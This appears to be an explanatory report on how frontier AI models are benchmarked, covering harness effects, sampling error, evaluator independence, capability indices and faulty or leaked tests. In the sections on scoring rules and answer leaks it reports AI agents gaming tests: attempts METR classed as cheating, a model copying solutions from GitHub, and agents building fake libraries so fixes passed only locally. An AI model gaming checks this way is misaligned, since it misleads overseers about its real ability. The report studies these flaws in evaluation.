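# The limits of frontier AI models: evidence from independent tests and real-world use

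## What is measured, and what a score depends on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas older systems did one job each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of general tests is no more than a year behind the best available. This boundary moves over time, so a failure recorded in 2025 may not be evidence about later models.

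OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build these models publish their own test results, called self-reported scores, with each release. Non-profits, universities, government institutes and paying customers also test the models, and records of everyday use show what people asked for and what they got. All of these sources provide evidence about what the best models still cannot do, but they need careful interpretation because test results never depend on the model alone.

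### From task to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In older benchmarks, a program sends the model a question and compares its answer with a key. Many current benchmarks instead test agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files, taking many steps toward a goal. The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It provides the instructions and tools, handles memory, and sets the rules for retrying after an error.

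SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, is a typical case. Each task starts from a problem reported in a real Python project. The harness gives the model the report and a copy of the code. The model requests a file or a command, the harness carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits a fix or the budget runs out. A grading program then runs the project's own tests. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

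Anthropic's guide calls each attempt a trial, the full record of it a transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, it may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

A program can grade answers cheaply and consistently, but it rejects good answers in a form that nobody foresaw. A second model can grade free text, but someone has to check its grades against those of human experts, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a test simulating an airline desk, found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the attempt was scored as a failure.

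A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 40% to above 80% in about a year. Near the top, large improvements in ability produce only small gains in score, because the tasks that remain are the hardest ones and any that are impossible because they are faulty. Anthropic also reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer work. Anthropic is describing its own product, but short tests can miss such gains in any model.

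### The same model at 62.7% and 98.6%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the games, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private set, using two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

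| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing only the harness (top row) raises the score by 36 points and cuts the cost of the run from $26,098 to $17,332. Changing only the effort (Standard column) produces scores from 17.5% to 62.7%. Oddly, the score is higher with no reasoning than with a little.

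Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long (compaction). OpenAI had argued for both settings two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once both were on. Without them, the model had to work out each game again after every move. It also lost track of its earliest moves, because the official harness discarded the oldest messages. OpenAI ran that test itself and has an interest in the higher number. ARC Prize's own runs on games outside the public set are better evidence, and they also show higher scores with the Provider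 Adapter.

I wouldn't call either column the true one.

 

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a common interface lets it compare models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself printed, set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

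A score therefore depends on the model, settings, harness, budget and scoring rule together. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the final score was only a lower bound on capability.

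The scoring rule can matter even more. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts it classified as cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers the second figure outside the test's reliable range.

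Several elements of a test often change together, and then nobody can tell which one changed the score. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

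Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. In Epoch's tests, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and one never received the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels of effort performed the same.

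### Sampling error

Chance moves a score even when the whole set-up stays fixed. The tasks are a sample of those that someone could have written, and a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range, two standard errors either way, is roughly 76% to 84%. On a set of 43 tasks, each task counts for 2.3 points, and the standard error at 80% is 6.1 points. A lead of one or two tasks on such a set is weak evidence that one model is better than another, though comparing their results task by task can give a more precise estimate of the difference.

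GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with 198 questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. That is consistent with the standard error of a single score in this range, which is about 3 points.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that passes 43 tasks out of 43 has a calculated error of zero, yet a model that fails 5% of such tasks on average would still pass all 43 about one time in nine. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If several attempts fail because the test machine ran out of memory, one fault is counted as several independent failures. Sampling formulas also don't account for a wrong answer key or a poor harness, which push the score in one direction no matter how many tasks there are.

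### Two meanings of "limit"

A claim that a model "can't" do something may mean that it fails even at its best, or that it fails too often to be relied on. A model that proves a hard theorem once in twenty attempts is capable of proving it. An agent that books the right flight nineteen times in twenty is also capable, but a travel agency would still have to check every ticket to catch the errors.

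Evidence of what a model can do at its best depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through budget, tools and instructions. OpenAI advises testers to use the strongest credible set-up when making claims about capability, and to keep the set-up the same when comparing models. One success shows that a model can do a task, provided that it didn't cheat and the answer wasn't in its training data (contamination). A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better harness. Anthropic adds that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken. Firm evidence of the limits of capability is therefore scarce. The best evidence comes from sound tasks that models keep failing even with generous budgets, including samples of professional work that experts judge.

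Dependability, or reliability, is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds. An average score doesn't show this, since 80% on 500 tasks could come from a model that always solves the same 400 or from one that has an 80% chance of solving each task. A user can learn to work around the first model's gaps but has to check everything the second one produces. Testers can distinguish the two by running the same tasks repeatedly, and they summarise the results with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed.

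Usage logs, trials with users and company records are also mainly evidence about reliability. They show ordinary people working with ordinary settings, so they are poor evidence of a model's best performance. A case report can establish that a failure happens, but not how often. Measures of task length are evidence about both reliability and best performance, since the tester chooses whether to require success half the time or 80% of the time. All of these interpretations assume construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is said to measure.

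### Who runs the test, and who can stop the result

"Independent" tests differ in four ways that matter: who wrote the tasks, who ran the model, who paid, and who could block publication. In OpenAI's July test on ARC-AGI-3, outsiders had written the games, but OpenAI ran the model and published the result. In September, ARC Prize ran the test itself. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own task suite, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The approved post still discloses how heavily the result depends on METR's judgement calls, but readers cannot know what, if anything, was removed.

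Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Smaller forms of support matter too. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many model hosts, paid for the credits that Epoch AI used on OpenRouter's platform to compare hosts. Epoch disclosed this and says it kept full editorial control.

Every outside test depends on access that the developer grants. Before release, the developer can refuse it. After release, anyone can pay to use most models, but the developer still sets usage caps and can change the model during a test. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, from gray-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its reasoning, and white-box access, which includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.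 As of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation groups that would gain from wider access, but the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly agrees that limited access is a problem. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that replicating a test may require a near-identical model version and complete documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

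In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said that some of them had days instead of weeks before a release, and that researchers often shared a single connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side". Short windows and low caps keep testers from drawing out everything a model can do, which makes its limits look tighter than they are. Dependence on goodwill distorts the evidence in the opposite direction, because it gives testers a reason to soften bad news.

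A few outside testers gained wider access in the autumn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its own results. Anthropic's standard of independence requires, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the developer they evaluate. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

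Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and the two companies still choose their reviewers. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

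These agreements mostly cover dangerous capabilities and company safeguards. Outsiders can usually test ordinary skills, such as fixing a bug or keeping accounts, on the released product, and they don't need the developer's approval to publish a bad score.

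## Fixed tests rerun by outside evaluators

Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize test released models themselves instead of collecting the developers' figures, so the developer does not choose the prompt, the number of attempts or which run to publish. Rerunning a test does not fix faults in the test itself, such as those auditors found in SWE-bench Verified and in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

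Epoch AI uses standard prompts and repeats its runs to reduce noise. ARC Prize wrote its own games, recruited people to play them for comparison, and built the software through which models play. Artificial Analysis, a company that sells AI market research, takes most of its tests from other organisations and runs them under standard conditions, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists. Every model gets the same instructions, with no worked examples. Reasoning models may write answers up to the maximum length their developers allow. If a request fails, the program retries up to 30 times, and a person reviews whatever still fails. For long office tasks, the company's own software gives the model an isolated computer with no internet access and up to 500 turns.

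Artificial Analysis has a commercial tie to the laboratories it ranks. It advertises subscriptions for them, starting at $3,000 a quarter, and "launch support" that includes independent validation. This doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to check the company's rankings against Epoch's.

### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI looked for inflated scores on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science test. It took one model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025, and compared the announced score with its own. OpenAI had announced 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Meta's announced score exceeded Epoch's by the most, with 69.8% announced for Llama 4 Maverick and 67% measured. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. That figure was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's own.

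For each model, Epoch divided the difference by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5 that is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight results was beyond 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

The data rule out large inflation on this test, but not small inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer could add about 4 to 6 points before a single comparison would detect it. Much of that error comes from the choice of questions, which affects both scores equally because the developer and Epoch used the same 198, so a stricter comparison would have left it out. Excluding Mistral, six of the seven announced scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. This could be luck, since coin tosses would produce a split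 at least that lopsided one time in eight.

GPQA-Diamond is also an easy case, because a multiple-choice test needs almost no harness and leaves little to disagree about. On agent tests, a developer can honestly report a score several times the official one. For example, OpenAI's own ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly three times the score with the official harness.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

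Because single benchmarks saturate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them into one scale that covers a longer period, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses an approach similar to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results link the two tests, so the index can compare A and C on the same scale even though they never took the same test.

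Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a pass/fail benchmark, the expected score is the chance that the model passes a randomly chosen task.

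The slope controls how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Between ECI 140 and ECI 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

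Each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor that depends on the benchmark, about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It could have chosen 30 and 50 without changing the fit, so the scale has no meaningful zero, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable". No point on the scale marks human ability.

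The index's formula also treats capability as a single number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at office work gets a value in between, which predicts neither result well. Epoch publishes a 90% range around each value, but the range covers only uncertainty within the formula, not the chance that the formula is wrong. Saturated benchmarks also limit the index, because a score near 100% shows only that the model is well above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so it needs a steady supply of harder tests.

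### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine tests and chooses the weights itself. Version 5.0.1 of this average, current since November 2026, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. A private test set contains tasks or answers that the tester keeps secret so that developers can't train models on them.

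| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 10% | No |
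| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through a command line | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level exam questions | 10% | No |

The private tests add up to 60% of the weight. For CritPt, it is the answers that are private.

The index combines different kinds of scores, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that a model did half of the work. For example, 10% of the index comes from correct answers on AA-Omniscience and 5% from not making answers up on that test. On AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google act as judges, and Artificial Analysis turns their decisions into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and are based on head-to-head results. It then subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points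 adds 0.75 points to the index. The judges' developers are among the companies at the top of the ranking, and Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to limit any favouritism toward a judge's own model family.

Models with similar overall scores can also have very different strengths. In researcher Sebastian Raschka's snapshot of version 5, Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

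### One pair of models, four versions of the index

Changes to the Artificial Analysis index can affect scores more than differences between models do. In January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50 because Artificial Analysis replaced three tests, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In September, two revisions within days erased Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra, and the October revision put Astra well ahead.

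| Version | Released in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 66 | 61 | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 57 | 55 | 40% |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 53 | 53 | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October | 49 | 57 | 60% |

The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber published the first three pairs of scores. Artificial Analysis confirms the tie at 53. Its announcement of version 4.2 confirms that Fable was ahead of Astra but gives no totals. The last pair comes from a comparison table that Google DeepMind published for its own Gemini 4 models.

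Version 4.2 dropped GPQA-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) considered saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and Astra did better on GDP.pdf. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced two tests that together carried only 15% of the weight. One of the replacements was Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%. The test counts for 10% of the index, so that difference is worth 0.7 index points. The difference is also uncertain because the test has only 66 tasks. Even though Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, the standard error of Astra's score could be as high as 6 percentage points.

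In October, version 5 removed SciCode, a programming test on which Fable had done better, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra has the best score of any model. Fable went from 5 points ahead to 8 points behind in less than two months. These changes don't show that Artificial Analysis favoured either company. It had planned version 5 for months and says it held changes back during the big launches. But a lead of a few points depends on which tests the index includes, so a buyer would do better to look at the tests closest to their own work. Buyers may also care about price, since Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63 when the two tied at 53.

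### Why open-weight models fell in version 5

With version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) built most of its Intelligence Index on private data for the first time, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell sharply. The best open model trailed the leading model by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

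That comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as open, although its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights. The best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, putting them 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GLM-5.3 had scored at least 42 under version 4.3, so it lost at least 10 points, while Astra gained 4 and Fable lost 4.

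IT之家 argues that developers had tuned open models to public questions and that hidden questions removed the resulting boost to their scores. The individual results only weakly support this. The private share of the index rose from 45% to 60% because of a single test, FrontierCode 2.0, and DeepSeek's open model did comparatively well on it, scoring 28% against 25.7% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. The widest gaps are on two tests that aren't private. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra scored 63%. At their weights in the index, those two tests can account for up to 7.5 points of the 12-point gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5.

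A more likely main cause is that version 5 gives more weight to specialist knowledge and long scientific work, where open models are weaker. Tuning to public questions may also have contributed. Artificial Analysis removed four tests with public questions at the same time, and if open models had inflated scores on those tests, removing them would also have widened the gap. Settling this would require testing the same models on public questions and on newly written ones of equal difficulty.

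The ECI results are less dramatic. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A model's score can depend on its settings nearly as much as on which company made it. According to IT之家, Opus 5.5 scores 23 index points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. A company that runs it at low effort gets performance much closer to that of the best downloadable models than it would expect from the headline ranking.

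### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The ARC-AGI-3 games test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task by trying things out. In one game, the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score depends on the number of actions, so Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it won. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is expected because the baseline leaves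 out everyone who got stuck.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% over the summer. Astra's two scores, published on the same day in September, were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize defends the lower figure on grounds of comparability, and also argues that the Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game. The model has to decide what to write down for later, and if it loses track of the rules, it has failed at something that matters in any long task. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

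OpenAI argues that the Standard harness discards its models' earlier reasoning, which they are trained to keep and do keep in ChatGPT and Codex. Preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI didn't write for these games. Human players could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, while models under the Standard harness could not. A common interface also affects some models more than others, because a model that relies heavily on hidden reasoning loses more than one that writes most of its thinking into visible notes.

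OpenAI's explanation may be incomplete. TNW points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting probably comes from keeping a fuller record of earlier moves. The Standard score would then partly measure how well Astra takes notes.

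The higher figure is the better evidence of what Astra can do. ARC Prize ran the test itself on games it hasn't published, and all six effort settings gave nearly the same score, so 99.9% wasn't one lucky run. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now finds that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the rules. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could solve the games. Only the Standard figure is suitable for comparing models from different companies, and it also shows how much worse Astra can perform when the surrounding software handles memory badly.

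Harnesses can do more than the Provider Adapter. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% officially. Strands tested its own product, so the claim needs an outside check. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and programs to predict the patrols' movements. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

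ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. The games are a narrow test with either harness, because their rules are fixed and every level has a definite end, which is rarely true of work outside a game. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### What fixed tests still separate

By the end of 2026, several once-difficult tests were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. In January, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when the top scores were about 90% and 97%. It dropped GPQA-Diamond in September. All three tests consist of short, self-contained questions with one checkable answer. ARC-AGI-3 was also saturated for Astra when run with the Provider Adapter, but models' scores still differ widely on the Standard harness.

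Short questions can still be hard enough to challenge models and distinguish between them. On HLE-Diamond in October, two models scored 68% and 37%, so even the better one missed about a third of the questions.

Models have more room to improve on longer work. On GDP.pdf in September, Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.2% and Fable 5.1 at 26.2%. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion set by experts, and tasks have nearly 13 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass about a third of tasks with 13 criteria. A model can therefore score 33% with answers that are mostly right, but a reader who needs a complete answer still has to check each one.

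On AutomationBench-AA in September, Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit for each objective it completed, but it fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows without breaking a rule. By that stricter measure, Fable 5.1 scored 32.1% and Opus 5 scored 28.3%. FrontierCode 2.0 is similarly strict. According to IT之家, it grades code on whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, while older coding tests checked only whether the code ran. In October, the best model with downloadable weights scored 28%.

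Some of these tests may not stay useful for long. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the best score that Artificial Analysis highlighted in early September was Astra's 59.1%, but by late October Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67%. The leading companies are already close together on the overall index. On version 5.0, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Astra scored 57, and no model led on all nine tests. A different choice of tests could easily reverse that order. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked a newer version of Astra, GPT-6.2, second.

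## Errors, leaks and weak validity in the tests

Outside evaluators who rerun a flawed test get results with the same flaws. A wrong answer key or an overly strict grading program marks correct work as wrong and lowers scores, while a lax grader passes incomplete work and raises them. Contamination raises the scores of models that saw the tasks or answers in training. When a test has weak construct validity, even an accurate score can be poor evidence of the ability the test is supposed to measure, so this flaw does not consistently raise or lower scores.

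### Tests that fail correct code

SWE-bench grades each fix with tests from the change that originally solved the problem. Programmers wrote those tests to check one solution, so the tests may require details that the problem report never mentions. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's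 type hints, but its tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the tests for one mathematics library task cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems the audit covered, not to the other 362. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The audit selected problems that a model had failed, which is a good way to find unfair tests but a poor way to find lax ones, because those mostly turn up among problems the model passed.

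*SWE-ABS* (2026) used stronger tests to recheck 11,041 passing fixes by 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two AI judges to look for over-strict tests in all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the judges flagged 23% of the tasks. On tasks with known labels, they caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. Thirty leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Relaxing the tests let 61% of the 2,186 failed fixes on flagged tasks pass.

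Thirty submissions on 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts. Relaxing the strict tests turns about 1,330 failures into passes, which adds about 9 points to the average score, while strengthening the lax tests removes 2,184 passes, or about 15 points. The two papers may not cover the same 30 submissions, and their revised tests could also contain errors. Still, lax tests seem to have raised the average score by more than strict tests lowered it.

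Strict tests matter more to anyone who wants to learn from the failures. The flagged tasks made up 23% of the total and had a 69% failure rate, which contributes 16 percentage points of failure. The other tasks had a 12% failure rate and contribute 9 points. Nearly two-thirds of the failures came from tasks with suspect tests. Relaxing those tests removes more than a third of all failures, so treating every failure as something the agents couldn't do would have considerably understated their ability.

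OpenAI had mixed interests in its audit. It sells models that compete on the benchmark, and progress there had slowed, so it might have welcomed the benchmark's end. But it had also built the set, so it was publishing its own mistakes.

### Answers that leak

Contamination is easiest to spot when a model passes a test that it should fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. That information may have come from Django's public release notes rather than the benchmark, but the task didn't provide it.

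OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test whether three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to prompt each model for details. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the fix and its line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much of them. The experiment is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

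An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during a test. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the original solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the testers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The copying inflated the score, but the model could apparently have solved about two-thirds of those tasks without it.

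Some agents still found shortcuts after network access was blocked. When they couldn't download a software library, they made a fake one that wasn't part of the fix they submitted. Their fixes passed in their own workspaces but failed when the testers applied them to a clean copy, which lacked the fake library.

The harness can leak answers too. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a page on Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, Princeton removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the file of worked examples in the agent's harness contained tasks from the test.

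### How a test with 30% broken tasks produced a score of 80.3%

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

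If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, the highest legitimate score would be 70%, or 512 tasks. The best reported score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so 75 passes need an explanation.

Part of the explanation is how OpenAI defines "broken". Its count includes tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, which can make correct work fail. It also includes tasks with lax tests, which let incomplete work pass and so don't lower the highest possible score. Lax tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. In a separate audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

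| Tasks treated as impossible | Share of the test | Highest legitimate score |
|---|---|---|
| All broken tasks, OpenAI's estimate | 30% | 70% |
| Engineers' count, without lax tests | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Agent-assisted count, without lax tests | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Individual's audit | 15–24% | 76–85% |

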